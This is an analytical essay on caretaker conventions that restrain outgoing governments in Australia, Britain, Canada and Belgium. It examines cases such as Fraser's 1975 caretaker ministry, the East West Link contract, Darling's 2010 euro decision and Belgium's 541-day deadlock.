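A much more severe case arose on 11 November 1975, when the governor-general, Sir John Kerr, dismissed Prime Minister Gough Whitlam after the Senate had refused to pass his Labor government's budget. Kerr made the opposition leader, Malcolm Fraser, prime minister until an election. Fraser had no majority in the House, which voted no confidence in him that afternoon. He had never had a mandate to govern, whereas most caretakers have lost one or are about to test theirs.

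Kerr therefore appointed Fraser on conditions. In his letter accepting the post, Fraser (1975) promised to get the budget through the Senate and then recommend an election for both houses. Until then his government would "make no appointments or dismissals" and start no new policies. Two days later, in his statement *The Caretaker Ministry* (1975), he added that he would hold no inquiries into the Whitlam government and would leave its policies unchanged until the election. He told ministers to do only what ordinary administration required. The government also agreed that, except in special circumstances, departments should create no new positions and postpone new provisional promotions.

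By then the ban on appointments had softened. Fraser's cabinet had agreed that if an appointment was unavoidable, it should not run past 1 January 1976, less than three weeks after polling day. The government still had to fill some posts, so it made short-term appointments, much as PM&C now recommends.

Tiernan and Menzies know of no other Australian case in which a governor-general required extra restrictions of this kind. The undertakings were probably easier to enforce than the ordinary convention, because Fraser's appointment depended on them and Kerr had just shown that he would dismiss a prime minister. The undertakings did not address the complaint of Whitlam's supporters that Fraser should not have been in office at all, since using power carefully does little to settle a dispute about how someone got it. Fraser won the election on 13 December by a large margin.

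### Why officials wrote the rules down

PM&C published the first detailed account of the conventions in its annual report for 1986–87. Officials have since revised the guidance after each election, and state governments have tended to adopt the same principles with local differences.

Tiernan and Menzies explain why public servants wanted written guidance. The conventions apply for about a month every three or four years, so at any election many officials are using them for the first time. They have to keep programs running, stay neutral and perhaps brief the opposition, while ministers' staff and journalists may know only vaguely what the rules require. A letter telling ministers to use their judgment does little to help an official decide how to respond when a minister asks for a favour.

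Under the current text, agencies should supply factual material on day-to-day business, but in most cases they should decline requests for policy advice unless the issue is urgent. They may refuse a request that needs significant resources or is clearly for use in the campaign. They can continue developing policy for whoever wins, provided this needs no contact with ministers' offices. During the 2025 campaign, IPAA ACT's podcast for public servants, *In caretaker mode* (2025), gave similar advice and suggested that newcomers talk to colleagues who had been through a caretaker period.

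Officials also risk more than ministers do if they breach the conventions. Two days before Queensland's 2004 election, the premier, Peter Beattie, announced a new route for a motorway bypass that would require the government to take over 14 private homes. The minister had told roads officials the night before to inform the residents, and they delivered letters by hand. The state's Crime and Misconduct Commission later found that the letter breached the caretaker conventions because it was not impartial. The commission had no power over the premier, but it considered a deliberate breach by an official to be possible misconduct that could lead to disciplinary action. It recommended no action against any individual and made 24 recommendations for the future.

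This imbalance gives officials a reason to want clear rules and to apply them too cautiously. Tiernan and Menzies describe how a rule meant to stop ministers packing boards with their allies grew, in some states and territories, into advice against making even mid-level appointments in which ministers have no part. Such caution does not help the next government, which inherits the vacancies. Tiernan and Menzies argue that the guidance is now meant both to restrain ministers and to shield public servants from controversy, and that these two purposes may be irreconcilable.

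Politicians who breach the conventions usually face only bad publicity. The prime minister or premier enforces the conventions, and the opposition understandably doesn't want the leader of the government to judge complaints about the government. Tiernan and Menzies note that, because no neutral body rules on complaints, accusations of breaches have become a regular campaign tactic.

### The East West Link contract

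A larger gap in the rule is that it does not cover contracts signed before the caretaker period begins, even if an election is near. In 2014 Victoria's Liberal-led government signed such a contract for the East West Link, a planned 18-kilometre road across Melbourne that was to start with a tolled motorway in the east, mostly in tunnel. ANAO's *Approval and Administration of Commonwealth Funding for the East West Link Project*, a federal audit, describes the road as a point of difference between the major parties. In September the Labor opposition announced that it would scrap the project if it won the election, pending the outcome of a court case that two local councils had brought against the planning approval. The government signed the contract on 29 September, two months before the election and before the state's caretaker period began.

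The Victorian Auditor-General's Office's *East West Link Project* (2015) describes how this happened. In August, officials advised that the courts could hear the councils' case quickly and that the government should resolve it before signing. Ministers chose not to seek an early hearing. Because the companies building the road were also worried, the state gave them extra compensation rights in case the court struck down the approval. The treasurer also signed a side letter promising to honour the contract. The auditors blamed an "overriding sense of urgency" to finish before the election and called the decision to sign imprudent.

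Labor won, suspended the work in December and agreed a settlement the following June. The auditors put the total cost at more than $1.1 billion for "little tangible benefit", of which the state hoped to recover about $320 million by selling properties it had bought. Around $503 million went on planning, procuring and establishing the project, and Victoria would have lost much of that even if it had never signed. The clearest cost of signing was about $645 million for termination, including $424 million paid to the consortium and an estimated $218 million to unwind an interest rate agreement attached to its loans.

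The old government does not deserve all the blame. The auditors found that nobody had given the new Labor government an updated comparison between cancelling the road and completing it, so Labor may have chosen the worse option. But Labor had campaigned on cancellation, and the old government knew that when it signed the contract.

This is close to the situation the convention is meant to prevent. Sir Paul Hasluck, then governor-general, said in a 1972 lecture that it was meant to stop an expiring government doing something its successor might try to cancel a month later. Had the government signed during the caretaker period, the contract would have counted as major on all of PM&C's tests, because it was very expensive, far from routine and bitterly contested, and ministers had to approve it.

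The contract had a termination clause, one of PM&C's recommended substitutes. Using it would have cost the state more than $900 million, so Labor negotiated a cheaper exit. Such a clause protects a successor only if the successor can afford to use it, and PM&C's advice does not mention the cost of termination.

### Commitments made before the starting date

Federal officials are instructed that government business continues as usual until the dissolution and that, apart from some talks between the opposition and public servants, there is no "pre-caretaker period".

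There are good arguments for starting restraint on a fixed date. Voters elect a government for a full term, and if restraint began whenever defeat looked likely, an opposition could halt any project by promising to cancel it. A date is also easy to check. It fits the accountability reason for restraint fairly well, since Victoria's parliament could still question ministers about the road in September 2014. But the risk of binding a successor grows gradually as an election approaches, so a fixed date is poorly suited to limiting that risk.

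A known date also gives ministers a reason to make decisions before the caretaker period begins, much as New Zealand's ministers did in 1996. Tiernan and Menzies report that an Australian Senate inquiry found that half of the grant approvals under the federal Regional Partnerships program came in the three months before the 2004 election. Some haste is harmless. For example, the Executive Council, the body through which ministers formally advise the governor-general, usually meets just before the dissolution to approve regulations, because it seldom meets afterwards. But officials have less to rely on before the period begins. In 2014 they had only their general duty to give frank advice, and the auditors thought they had sometimes failed in it by setting out options without recommending one. The two main departments involved disagreed and rejected the auditors' recommendations.

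One remedy would be to start some restrictions earlier. Lynelle Briggs, who reviewed appointments to federal government boards, proposed banning direct ministerial appointments in the six months before an election is due, as AICD's *Briggs review leads to shakeup of public sector board appointments* reports. AAP's *Apparent nepotism uncovered in jobs for mates report* quotes her calling such appointments "bequests in the dying days of a government". The government left the ban out of its new framework, released in December 2025, according to Pittwater Online News (2025).

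Six months is a sixth of a federal term, a long time to stop ministers doing part of their job, and prime ministers can call elections early. But the proposal covers only appointments, and posts can usually be left vacant or filled temporarily. A similar rule for contracts could be narrower, applying only to very large commitments that the opposition has promised to cancel. It might require ministers either to wait or to cap the cost of cancelling. Contractors would charge more for accepting that risk, but the public would see the price before the vote.

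Even this would miss commitments that build up over years. 3AW's *Chief economist tees off on estimated $12b Suburban Rail Loop loss* (2026) reported in August 2026 that, according to a secret briefing to Victoria's Labor premier, abandoning a planned railway around Melbourne would waste more than $12 billion. That estimate came months before the election campaign. Labor lost office in November after 12 years (The Straits Times, *Australia's conservatives win landslide victory in bellwether Victoria state*, 2026), and within days the new premier, Jess Wilson, said she was "very concerned" about the railway's cost (3AW, *'I'm very concerned'*, 2026). Most of what any government inherits comes from predecessors who had a valid mandate, and caretaker rules can do little about it.

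### The boat on election day

Officials faced a different problem on election day, 21 May 2022. Australian authorities had intercepted a suspected asylum-seeker boat, and ministers in Scott Morrison's Liberal-led government wanted voters to hear about it before the polls closed. The ministers had been warning that a Labor victory would revive people smuggling.

The Conversation's *Officials resisted Morrison government's attempt to have them amplify election-day boat arrival* describes the events, drawing on the Home Affairs department's own review. Late in the morning on election day, the home affairs minister's office told the department that the prime minister's office wanted a statement about the boat published urgently. It asked officials to email the statement to a list of journalists and to have the border force tweet it, but they declined to do either. The department's head, Mike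 Pezzullo, told staff to post the statement on the usual website, "no more and no less". Just after one o'clock, minutes before the statement appeared, a journalist asked Morrison about the boat at a press conference. The Liberal Party sent out millions of text messages about it.

The Canberra Times' *Andrews denies pressure over boat arrival* reports that the office of the minister, Karen Andrews, allowed 15 minutes to draft and publish the statement, and that the review found officials were pressured to release it before the operation was over. Andrews maintained that the public needed to know.

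Pezzullo reasoned that the minister could decide whether publication was in the public interest, but that officials should not promote the news for what they judged to be mainly political purposes. The distinction is sensible but thin, because by publishing at all, the department gave the government's story an official source, which the party could spread without further help. Pezzullo acknowledged that the hardest question never arose, because the minister's office did not insist. An explicit order to tweet would have brought the minister's authority into conflict with public servants' legal duty to be apolitical.

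The new Labor government had asked Pezzullo to investigate events he had taken part in. The Canberra Times' *There's a lot more we can learn from Coalition's election-day boat stunt* calls this a clear conflict of interest and suggests that Labor knew what kind of report it would get. The timeline of requests and refusals is easier to trust than the conclusion that everyone in the department acted with integrity.

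The announcement did not bind the next government, so the rules on major decisions were of little use. The guidance on ministers' websites even allows urgent operational information in the public interest, such as information about military operations. Pezzullo proposed a stricter rule that the government release no sensitive and politically significant information during a caretaker period unless there was a threat to life or another urgent safety concern. PM&C did not include this rule in the December 2024 edition, so an official who gets a similar telephone call at the next election will have to work out the same distinction.

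### A convention that officials added

PM&C did add a paragraph to the new edition's overview stating that, by a convention successive governments have accepted, ministers do not seek documents "recording the deliberations of ministers in previous governments".

Rex Patrick, a former senator who campaigns for open government, argues in *PM's Caretaker Conventions. Who is taking care of whom?* (2025) that no such convention exists. He accepts that new governments do not look at their predecessors' cabinet papers, but points out that ministers keep many other records, which a successor may need to understand what the government has been doing. When he made a freedom of information request to PM&C for evidence of the broader convention, it found only documents about the convention on cabinet papers. The official who proposed the wording had acknowledged that the view might not be universal.

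Patrick has a stake in this because he fought the government in court over access to a former minister's documents. The same sentence also appears later in the guidance under "Cabinet documents", where it is uncontroversial, so someone may have copied it into the overview without noticing that its meaning is broader there. Even so, a minister who follows the overview literally could know less about a predecessor's commitments than the officials who manage them. That would be odd for rules meant to protect an incoming government's freedom of action.

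The episode also shows how easily the people who record a convention can change it. By Jennings's test, an official cannot create a convention by drafting a paragraph, but once the paragraph is in the official guide, public servants will treat it as the rule, and later editions may cite it as long-standing. PM&C already seeks both major parties' agreement before it restarts government advertising in a campaign, and it could do the same before adding a convention to the guide. This would catch honest mistakes, but it might not have stopped this one, since ministers on both sides may be happy to keep their papers from their successors.

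## Britain and Canada: emergencies during the restricted period

Britain had no equivalent of Australia's guide in May 2010, when a financial emergency arrived before it was clear who would govern. Hazell and Riddell had urged a parliamentary committee that February to support written rules on caretaker governments, in *Opening the door to the secret garden* (2010), but officials had published only a draft chapter. On Thursday 6 May, voters gave no party a majority. On Sunday, while the Conservatives and Liberal Democrats were still negotiating, European finance ministers met in Brussels to contain the Greek debt crisis before the markets opened the next morning.

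Alistair Darling, Labour's chancellor of the exchequer (finance minister), attended for Britain, although his party had come second and was likely to leave office within days. The Institute for Government reports that he kept George Osborne, the Conservative finance spokesman, and Vince Cable, his Liberal Democrat counterpart, informed during the talks. Their parties took office together that week.

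The ministers agreed on up to €750 billion in emergency loans. Euro countries would guarantee €440 billion, the International Monetary Fund would supply up to €250 billion, and the European Commission could borrow €60 billion against the EU's budget. Britain stayed out of the guarantee, but it paid into the EU budget and so shared the risk on the €60 billion. The Commission later used that borrowing power to lend to Ireland and Portugal.

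Darling could not defer the decision, and refusing would have achieved little, because ministers could approve the €60 billion fund by a qualified majority without Britain. The next government could not withdraw from it alone, either. Darling did most of what a caretaker can do. But informing Osborne and Cable was weaker than getting their agreement, and Conservative ministers later blamed Labour for Britain's share of the risk. A short published note of what Darling had asked the two men and how they had replied would have made that argument easier to settle.

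### The British rules

The Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet, published *The Cabinet Manual* in 2011. It advises ministers to be cautious about starting anything "of a continuing or long-term character" during an election campaign, after an unclear result or after losing a confidence vote. They should postpone major policy decisions, large or contentious contracts and some senior appointments, unless delay would be "detrimental to the national interest or wasteful of public money". If a decision cannot wait, they may use a temporary arrangement or consult the opposition.

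New Zealand's ministers must try a holding arrangement before consultation, whereas Britain's may choose either. Britain's exception for wasted money is also generous, because almost any delay to a large project costs something and a government in a hurry can usually find a figure to justify signing. Under the manual, ministers need not weigh that figure against what it would cost a successor to cancel, and the cancellation cost was the larger problem with Melbourne's East West Link.

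The Cabinet Office's *General election guidance 2024* (2024) adds that ministers should postpone a policy decision if a new government would probably want the chance to decide it differently. Ministers therefore have to consider whether the parties are likely to disagree, as well as the size of the decision. The guidance also lets departments avoid making an appointment by leaving the post vacant, extending the current holder's term, or making an offer that the next government must confirm.

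Cabinet committees do not normally meet during the campaign. If an urgent matter needs a collective decision, departments should consult the cabinet secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant. Ministers may attend international summits and argue for existing policy, but should be cautious about new commitments. If a summit decision could divide the British parties, officials should ask the head of their department what position to take.

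Spending is subject to a stronger check. In each department, one senior official answers to Parliament for how it uses public money. If this official objects to spending that looks improper or poor value, it can go ahead only if the minister directs it in writing. Normally the direction goes to the national auditor, who usually passes it to a committee of MPs. Because no committee exists during an election campaign, the department should instead publish the direction and the official's reasons immediately, subject to commercial and other sensitivities, so voters may learn of the objection before they vote.

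### Energy bills in the summer of 2022

These rules do not cover a prime minister who resigns between elections. Boris Johnson announced his resignation on 7 July 2022, after dozens of ministers quit, and stayed in office until 6 September while Conservative Party members chose between Liz Truss and Rishi Sunak. Energy prices had risen sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine. On 26 August the energy regulator announced that its price cap would rise on 1 October, taking a typical household's annual bill from £1,971 to £3,549.

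Johnson's office said that, by convention, major fiscal decisions were for the next prime minister to make. Ministers kept administering the help they had announced in May, including £400 for each household, and the Treasury prepared further options for whoever won. Gordon Brown, a former Labour prime minister, wanted Johnson and the two candidates to agree an emergency budget in August. The Confederation of British Industry, a business lobby, also called for the three to agree a plan.

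Truss announced her scheme on 8 September, two days after taking office. It held a typical household's bill to about £2,500 a year. Officials had 23 days to get it running before it took effect on 1 October, the day the higher cap would have applied. Households therefore got help in time, and the wait harmed them mainly by causing several weeks of worry about an increase that never fully took effect. Businesses probably fared worse. The cap did not protect them, and a company whose contract ended in August had to decide whether to sign a new one without knowing if help was coming.

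Acting sooner would also have meant choosing between the candidates' programmes, since Truss stressed tax cuts and Sunak was more willing to make direct payments. A stopgap would not have avoided this problem. Labour proposed freezing the cap for six months, at an estimated cost of £29 billion, which the next government could not have recovered once it was spent. A successor can cut short the rest of such a policy, as Truss's own scheme shows. She promised it for two years, but less than six weeks later her new chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, cut the universal guarantee to six months.

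### Whether a majority government needs to hold back

Johnson's government still had a comfortable majority. On 18 July, eleven days after he announced his departure, it won a confidence vote in the House of Commons by 349 to 238. Craig (2026), in *Uncomfortable, But Not Unconstitutional*, argues that a government keeps its right to govern until it loses a formal confidence vote or an election is called. On this view, Johnson's government had no reason to restrain itself.

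Craig was defending the right of a later prime minister to take over without an election, but his argument is also relevant to outgoing leaders. He thinks British voters choose a team of ministers and a manifesto as well as a local MP. If so, Johnson had a better electoral claim than either candidate to succeed him, since he had led the team that won in 2019. Leaving the decision to Truss meant leaving it to a leader chosen only by her party.

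The usual reasons for restraint were weaker than during an election. The House could still question ministers, although it was on its summer break for most of the period, and the same party would stay in power. But Johnson had lost the support of many of his own ministers, and his successor would have to carry out any new scheme and defend it to voters. Some of those who served in his last weeks accepted limits on that basis. Robert Buckland, who returned to the cabinet as Welsh secretary, told the Institute for Government he was "absolutely clear that we were not there to initiate new policy".

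On balance, Johnson had good reason to leave a long-term scheme to his successor, but he could have done more to prepare for one. There were only two candidates, both from his own party, and he could have asked them to agree on some relief that either would keep. His restraint was also uneven. On 1 September, in his last week, he promised £700 million for Sizewell C, a planned nuclear power station. The money had been set aside the year before, so he could call it existing policy, but the station would take many years to build.

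### Starmer's defence plan in 2026

The same question arose when Keir Starmer announced on 22 June 2026 that he would resign as prime minister. Andy Burnham was the clear favourite to replace him. Downing Street promised no "major" new policy decisions or spending pledges in the meantime, according to the Irish Examiner's *Keir Starmer pledges 'smooth transition' after face-to-face talks with Andy Burnham*. But Starmer intended to publish a long-delayed defence investment plan before a NATO summit on 7 July.

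John Healey had resigned as defence secretary over the plan earlier that month, and one of his allies warned against issuing something "half-baked" before the new leader arrived. The Independent's *Burnham latest* reports that Burnham's team wanted him to have the final say. Starmer kept to his timetable. The plan promised an additional £15 billion, but a third of the money still had to be found in a budget later in the year, according to documents released with the plan and cited in Hiru News' *Starmer leaves Burnham facing defence funding gap*.

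Burnham took office on 20 July and made Healey his finance minister. Healey had accused the Treasury of spending too little on the military and was now responsible for finding the money, as PBS's *UK's new prime minister gathers his cabinet after sweeping away Starmer supporters* notes.

Starmer could reasonably argue that he had committed himself to the plan weeks before resigning and that the summit had a fixed date. Burnham could also revise the plan, since it was not binding. But £5 billion of the promised £15 billion was missing, so the next government would have to find the money or disappoint its allies. Starmer could easily have avoided the dispute by asking Burnham to approve the plan when they met for an hour the day after Starmer announced his resignation. Dan Jarvis, the outgoing defence secretary, suggested that Burnham did support it. If so, most of the objection no longer applies,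 but Burnham had not spoken publicly about the plan when it came out, so the public had to rely on Jarvis's word.

Starmer handled information-sharing better. He allowed civil servants to begin talks with leadership candidates before nominations had closed, according to Lago (2026), in *Starmer clears civil service access talks with Labour leadership candidates*. Such talks let a likely successor prepare decisions that the outgoing government is putting off, which makes delay less harmful.

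Simon Case, who was cabinet secretary during the 2022 transition, wants written rules for mid-term changes of prime minister. Markson (2026), in *Cabinet Manual update 'should codify' process for mid-term prime minister switches*, quotes him complaining that Britain has become "very accepting of legacy-focused announcements, speeches and foreign travel" by departing leaders. Case accepts that these leaders keep their full legal powers, but he thinks their conduct should follow the spirit of the election rules.

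The government may soon have a chance to act on this. Three weeks before he resigned, Starmer (2026) announced the manual's first update since 2011. In her *Letter from Dame Antonia Romeo DCB, Cabinet Secretary*, Romeo (2026) told MPs that the government would consult parliamentary committees on a draft in the autumn and aimed to publish in early 2027. But when an MP asked whether the update would establish new conventions, the government replied that the manual is a "record of fact" describing existing ones (UK Parliament, 2026). It is unclear what officials could record about mid-term resignations on that basis. Departing prime ministers have generally accepted that some restraint is proper but have disagreed in practice about how much.

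### Canada's list

Canada has a more explicit test. Its Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet, updated its election guidelines when the 2025 campaign began. Under the Government of Canada's *Guidelines on the conduct of Ministers, Ministers of State, exempt staff* (2025), a government should, as far as possible, confine itself to:

1. routine business, or
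2. matters that cause no controversy, or
3. urgent measures that serve the public interest, or
4. steps that a new government could undo without excessive expense or upheaval, or
5. proposals that the opposition parties have accepted, in cases where it makes sense to consult them.

The items are joined by "or", so a decision needs to meet only one. Read literally, the list would let a government adopt a bitterly disputed policy in mid-campaign, without any urgency, if its successor could easily repeal it. The government could also make an irreversible decision without consulting anyone, if the matter was urgent enough and the decision was in the public interest. The guidelines' closing summary is narrower, because it confines the government to necessary business that is "either routine or urgent". A cautious official would probably follow the summary and treat easy reversal as a reason to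 prefer one urgent measure over another.

In emergencies such as natural disasters, the government has a "free hand" to protect the public. Under the guidelines, restraint can also require action. For example, ministers may have to lodge an appeal in a court case before the deadline so that the next government does not lose the right to appeal.

Under the guidelines, ministers may keep negotiating a treaty at a critical moment if Canada does not control the timetable, but they should avoid irreversible steps such as ratification. Stephen Harper's government roughly followed this approach in October 2015, when it concluded talks on a Pacific trade agreement two weeks before an election that it lost. The new government consulted the public before deciding what to do, and Canada ratified a revised version in 2018.

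### Tariffs in the middle of a campaign

The latest guidelines were tested early. Mondaq's *Caretaker convention in Trump era* (2025) notes that, when they appeared, the government already seemed likely to need to respond to economic threats from US President Donald Trump before the 28 April vote. Mark Carney had been prime minister for nine days when he called the election. Parliament had not sat since he took office, so the House had not had a chance to express confidence in him.

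On 26 March Trump announced a 25% tariff on imported cars. Carney left the campaign trail to chair a cabinet committee in Ottawa and spoke to provincial premiers. On 3 April, the day the American tariff took effect, he announced a matching one. Canada would charge 25% on American vehicles that did not meet the rules of the North American trade agreement, and on the non-Canadian and non-Mexican content of those that did. The Canadian tariff excluded car parts, because factories on both sides of the border depend on them. It took effect on 9 April.

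Carney defended the counter-tariff on cars as a reluctant response to an unjustified American measure, designed to do as much damage as possible in the United States and as little as possible in Canada. He promised to spend the proceeds on affected workers and businesses. The decision fits two items on the Canadian list. It was arguably urgent, since waiting until May would have left the American tariff unanswered for about a month. It was also fairly easy to reverse, because the cabinet had imposed it by order and could repeal it the same way. The government repealed many of its other counter-tariffs this way that September, but kept the one on cars.

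The follow-up on 15 April is harder to judge. The government offered carmakers relief from the new tariff if they kept producing and investing in Canada, and gave other manufacturers six months' relief on some American supplies. This was a natural part of the response, because relief limits the harm a tariff does at home. But it also meant choosing which industries to help less than two weeks before an election in which car workers' jobs were a major issue.

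### Urgency, reversibility and consultation

Darling had less than a weekend to respond. Carney could have waited for the election result, but waiting would have somewhat weakened Canada's bargaining position. Johnson knew that his successor would arrive more than three weeks before bills rose. Judged on urgency alone, he had the weakest case of the three for acting, provided that officials prepared a scheme in advance.

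The decisions also differed in how easily a successor could undo them. Britain could not leave the European loan fund on its own, while a Canadian cabinet could end the car tariff with a new order. Energy support is partly reversible, because a new government can stop future payments but cannot recover past ones.

Consultation should matter most when a decision is both urgent and hard to reverse, since the successor will get no later chance to influence it. By this standard, Darling was right to contact both parties that might govern next. Carney had less need to seek agreement, and Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, also favoured retaliation. The guidelines ask ministers only to consider informing the opposition in such cases, which is weaker than Australia's expectation that they will usually consult it. Johnson could have shortened the wait by consulting his two possible successors.

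### Whether the exception favours the incumbent

An emergency can give a prime minister an advantage that no opponent can match. Carney could announce tariffs in Ottawa as head of government, while Poilievre could only say what he would do. Carney had also pledged a C$2 billion fund for the car industry on the day Trump announced the tariff, but he did so as a party leader campaigning for election. Voters may not have paid much attention to the difference between his two roles.

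The Institute on Governance, a Canadian think tank, doubted during the campaign that Carney's opponents would give him much leeway. The Liberals were far behind in the polls in January but won in April. Trump's threats probably helped them, as did Justin Trudeau's departure, and it is hard to tell how much Carney's official announcements contributed.

The main reply is that doing nothing can also affect an election. If Carney had left the tariff unanswered, voters might have punished him for weakness or rewarded him for caution, and car workers would have borne the consequences either way. The Cabinet Office's *May 2026 elections guidance on conduct for civil servants* (2026) likewise advises departments thinking of deferring an announcement to consider whether the delay could itself influence the result.

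This is a good defence of making the decision, but not of having the prime minister announce it. Canada's guidelines tell departments to make necessary announcements in their own name, without party material. They allow an exception if a prime minister's silence on a major event would damage "Canadian interests or prestige", and a trade war with the United States easily qualifies. A government could reduce the advantage its party gains from the announcement by briefing the other party leaders beforehand and giving them the same factual material. It could also set an early expiry date for the measure, so that whoever won the election would have to decide whether to keep it.

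## Belgium and the Netherlands: caretaker governments that last for months

New Zealand's longest caretaker period lasted 59 days, and Canada's in 2025 lasted about five weeks. A government can put off most decisions for that long. After its June 2010 election, Belgium took 541 days to form a government, during a European debt crisis. By the end, its caretakers had got a full budget passed, chosen a new head of the central bank and sent forces to a war.

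The talks took so long partly because Dutch-speaking and French-speaking Belgians vote for different parties. *Taking Care of Policy in Times of Crisis* (Brans, Pattyn and Bouckaert, 2016) reports that Flemish nationalists came first in the north with 27.8% of the vote there, while the Socialists came first in the south with 37.6%. The two disagreed about how far to divide the Belgian state, and about work and pensions. A former adviser to one of the king's mediators counted nine attempts at an agreement, according to IPS Journal.

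### The doctrine of current affairs

An outgoing Belgian government may handle only "current affairs", a term that neither the constitution nor any statute defines. Lexgo's *Current business* (2010), a legal note written during that year's deadlock, derives it from two principles. The first is that public services have to continue, so ministers cannot just leave. The second is that parliament must be able to hold ministers to account. Its ultimate sanction, removing them, does not work on a government that has already resigned, so ministers should do little that parliament cannot control.

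Courts and legal scholars generally accept three classes of decision as current affairs:

1. **Daily management:** regular business of limited political importance that raises no policy question.
2. **Business already under way:** important decisions that complete a process begun before the government resigned, if ministers had already made all the policy choices.
3. **Urgent matters:** decisions needed quickly to prevent serious harm to the essential interests of the country or of some group of citizens.

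A decision needs to fit only one class. None of the classes depends on how hard a decision would be to reverse, and unlike New Zealand's steps, they do not require ministers to try a stopgap or consult other parties first. The Belgian rule is looser in this respect, but it has more legal force because the Council of State, Belgium's highest administrative court, can suspend or annul an executive act that falls outside current affairs.

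The court's rulings on decrees show how the classes work. Many laws have little effect until ministers issue a decree with the practical details. In *Gemeente Schaarbeek* (1983), the court held that ministers should issue a decree as soon as possible if it is "indispensable" to a law already in force. A caretaker who withheld such a decree would block a decision parliament had already made, much as South Korea's acting presidents did when they withheld judicial appointments.

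But many laws need decrees, so this test alone would let caretakers do a lot. Lexgo cites a later ruling, *Penneman* (1989), as also requiring that the decree be urgent, for example because the law sets a deadline.

Suppose parliament creates a compensation fund and the government then resigns. If the law requires payments from 1 January, ministers may issue the decree that sets up the claims procedure, because it is indispensable and urgent. If there is no deadline, they may still issue it if it completes a procedure that began before they resigned and has run normally, and if it raises no matter of general political importance. If ministers still have to choose which victims qualify and the choice is not urgent, the Council of State could annul the decree.

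The doctrine has a large exception for powers that the government shares with parliament, because parliament can protect itself by voting no. A caretaker government can therefore introduce bills as usual, and even join parliament in declaring which articles of the constitution are open to amendment. In December 2010 Lexgo questioned whether the government's reluctance to act in many areas was justified, and suggested that the reasons might be more political than legal.

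### What the caretakers did

Prime Minister Yves Leterme's government had resigned seven weeks before the election. The king accepted the resignation on 26 April 2010, and Leterme's office issued a two-page circular on current affairs the same day. On 7 May the cabinet approved a second circular, on spending. Contracts and subsidies that a minister or senior manager could normally approve alone now often had to go to the full cabinet after finance inspectors and the treasury had cleared them. Without a new budget, departments received "provisional twelfths", monthly shares of the previous year's budget, which parliament usually released three months at a time.

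The spending controls apply even to small, routine purchases. Under a similar circular in 2024, the cabinet approved a purchase of laptops, according to news.belgium.be's *Toepassing van de omzendbrief over de begrotingsbehoedzaamheid* (2024). Other cabinet decisions that year covered hiring three IT analysts, maintaining green spaces, and cleaning contracts for the food safety agency. Such checks make it hard for one minister to make a large commitment unnoticed, but they also take up the cabinet's time with purchases that no successor would object to.

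In the autumn of 2010 ministers observed the caretaker limits fairly closely. Lexgo reports that they could not strengthen Belgium's military presence in Afghanistan, renew long-term plans for the cities or appoint senior officials. Fedasil, the agency that houses asylum seekers, had been without a director-general since April.

At the same time, Belgium held the EU's rotating presidency from July to December, so it chaired most meetings of ministers from member countries. Preparations had started before the government fell, so the presidency counted as business already under way. Civil servants and diplomats did much of the work, and ministers from Belgium's regional governments, which still had full powers, chaired some of the meetings. Brans and colleagues report that observers considered the presidency a success, judged by the decisions it produced. The role suited a caretaker government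 because the presiding country mainly helps others reach agreement.

Belgium departed more clearly from the status quo in March 2011, when it joined the international air campaign in Libya. Joining was neither daily management nor a process begun before the government resigned. The government could argue that it was urgent, and parliament approved it with what Brans and colleagues call "exceptional unanimity". Five months earlier, the same ministers had been unable to reinforce a mission that Belgium had already joined.

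In May 2011 parliament also passed a full budget, the first that a Belgian caretaker government had obtained. King Albert II had asked for a revised budget, and its defenders said it would restore financial markets' confidence. The European Commission was also pressing Belgium to reduce its deficit, and the caretakers sent it plans that included levies on banks and nuclear power producers. Meeting EU obligations counts as continuing existing policy, but Brans and colleagues note that a government drafting a budget plan for several years has plenty of room to make new choices.

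Ministers also appointed a new governor of the National Bank. Brans and colleagues consider this incompatible with the accepted view of a caretaker's role, but the government justified the appointment as part of a reform of financial supervision.

Some of the smaller decisions were also less neutral than they looked. The government extended subsidies for crime prevention workers in cities and contracts for university scientists. Both fields were candidates for transfer to the regions, which was one of the main subjects of the coalition talks, so the extensions preserved the federal government's role in fields it might soon have to give up. They were probably still right, because letting the money lapse would have favoured supporters of the transfer and put people out of work.

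### Parliament's approval in place of a mandate

Unlike the ministers, the parliament elected in June 2010 had a fresh mandate. In normal times, a coalition agreement and strict party discipline leave Belgian MPs little room for initiatives of their own. During the deadlock they introduced about 2,100 proposals and put 67 to a vote, according to figures cited by Brans and colleagues. Majorities varied by issue. Sometimes the old coalition voted together, and at other times MPs divided by language or between left and right.

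This gives the caretakers' more ambitious decisions a reasonable defence. If the limits exist to protect parliament's control over ministers, a vote by parliament removes much of the objection. New Zealand's caretakers usually had to ask party leaders how a majority would vote, but Belgian ministers could find out by holding a vote.

Pitseys (2019), in *Le salut par les affaires courantes*, questions this defence. In December 2018 Charles Michel's coalition lost its largest party and resigned rather than face a confidence vote, and the king kept it on as a caretaker until elections the following May. Pitseys asks whether a working democracy needs a government answerable to parliament as well as a working parliament. MPs can reject a caretaker government's bill, but they cannot remove the government if it carries out an approved bill badly.

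People interviewed by Brans and colleagues confirmed that several of the MPs' proposals in 2010 and 2011 came from the caretaker coalition, which used this route to save time and avoid accusations of overstepping. Parliament kept its control because the proposals still needed a majority, but voters could not easily tell who was responsible for them.

Belgium found a more complete solution when Covid-19 arrived. The federal government had lacked a majority since December 2018 and was limited to current affairs, according to a Belgian report for the Société de législation comparée (2021). In March 2020 parliament voted confidence in Sophie Wilmès's minority government and gave it special powers for a limited time. This answered Pitseys's objection while the arrangement lasted, because parliament could withdraw its confidence.

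### How well Belgium did

The deadlock does not seem to have hurt Belgium's economy. *Do government formation deadlocks really damage economic growth* (Albalate and Bel i Queralt) compared Belgium with a weighted mix of other countries chosen to resemble it before the deadlock, and found that Belgian output per person grew faster during the 541 days than the comparison predicted. This is good evidence against the claim that a long deadlock must hurt growth in the short run. But it doesn't measure the harm from delayed reforms, and most other countries do not have regional governments that can carry on with so much of the work.

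Bouckaert and Brans, who co-wrote the 2016 study, had already stressed the regions' role in their 2012 article *Governing without government*, concluding that the division of powers largely averted the risk of complete government failure. The 2016 study adds that up to half of federal policy, by one estimate, consists of carrying out EU rules, and that senior officials stay in their posts when governments change. Tighter spending controls also produced modest savings.

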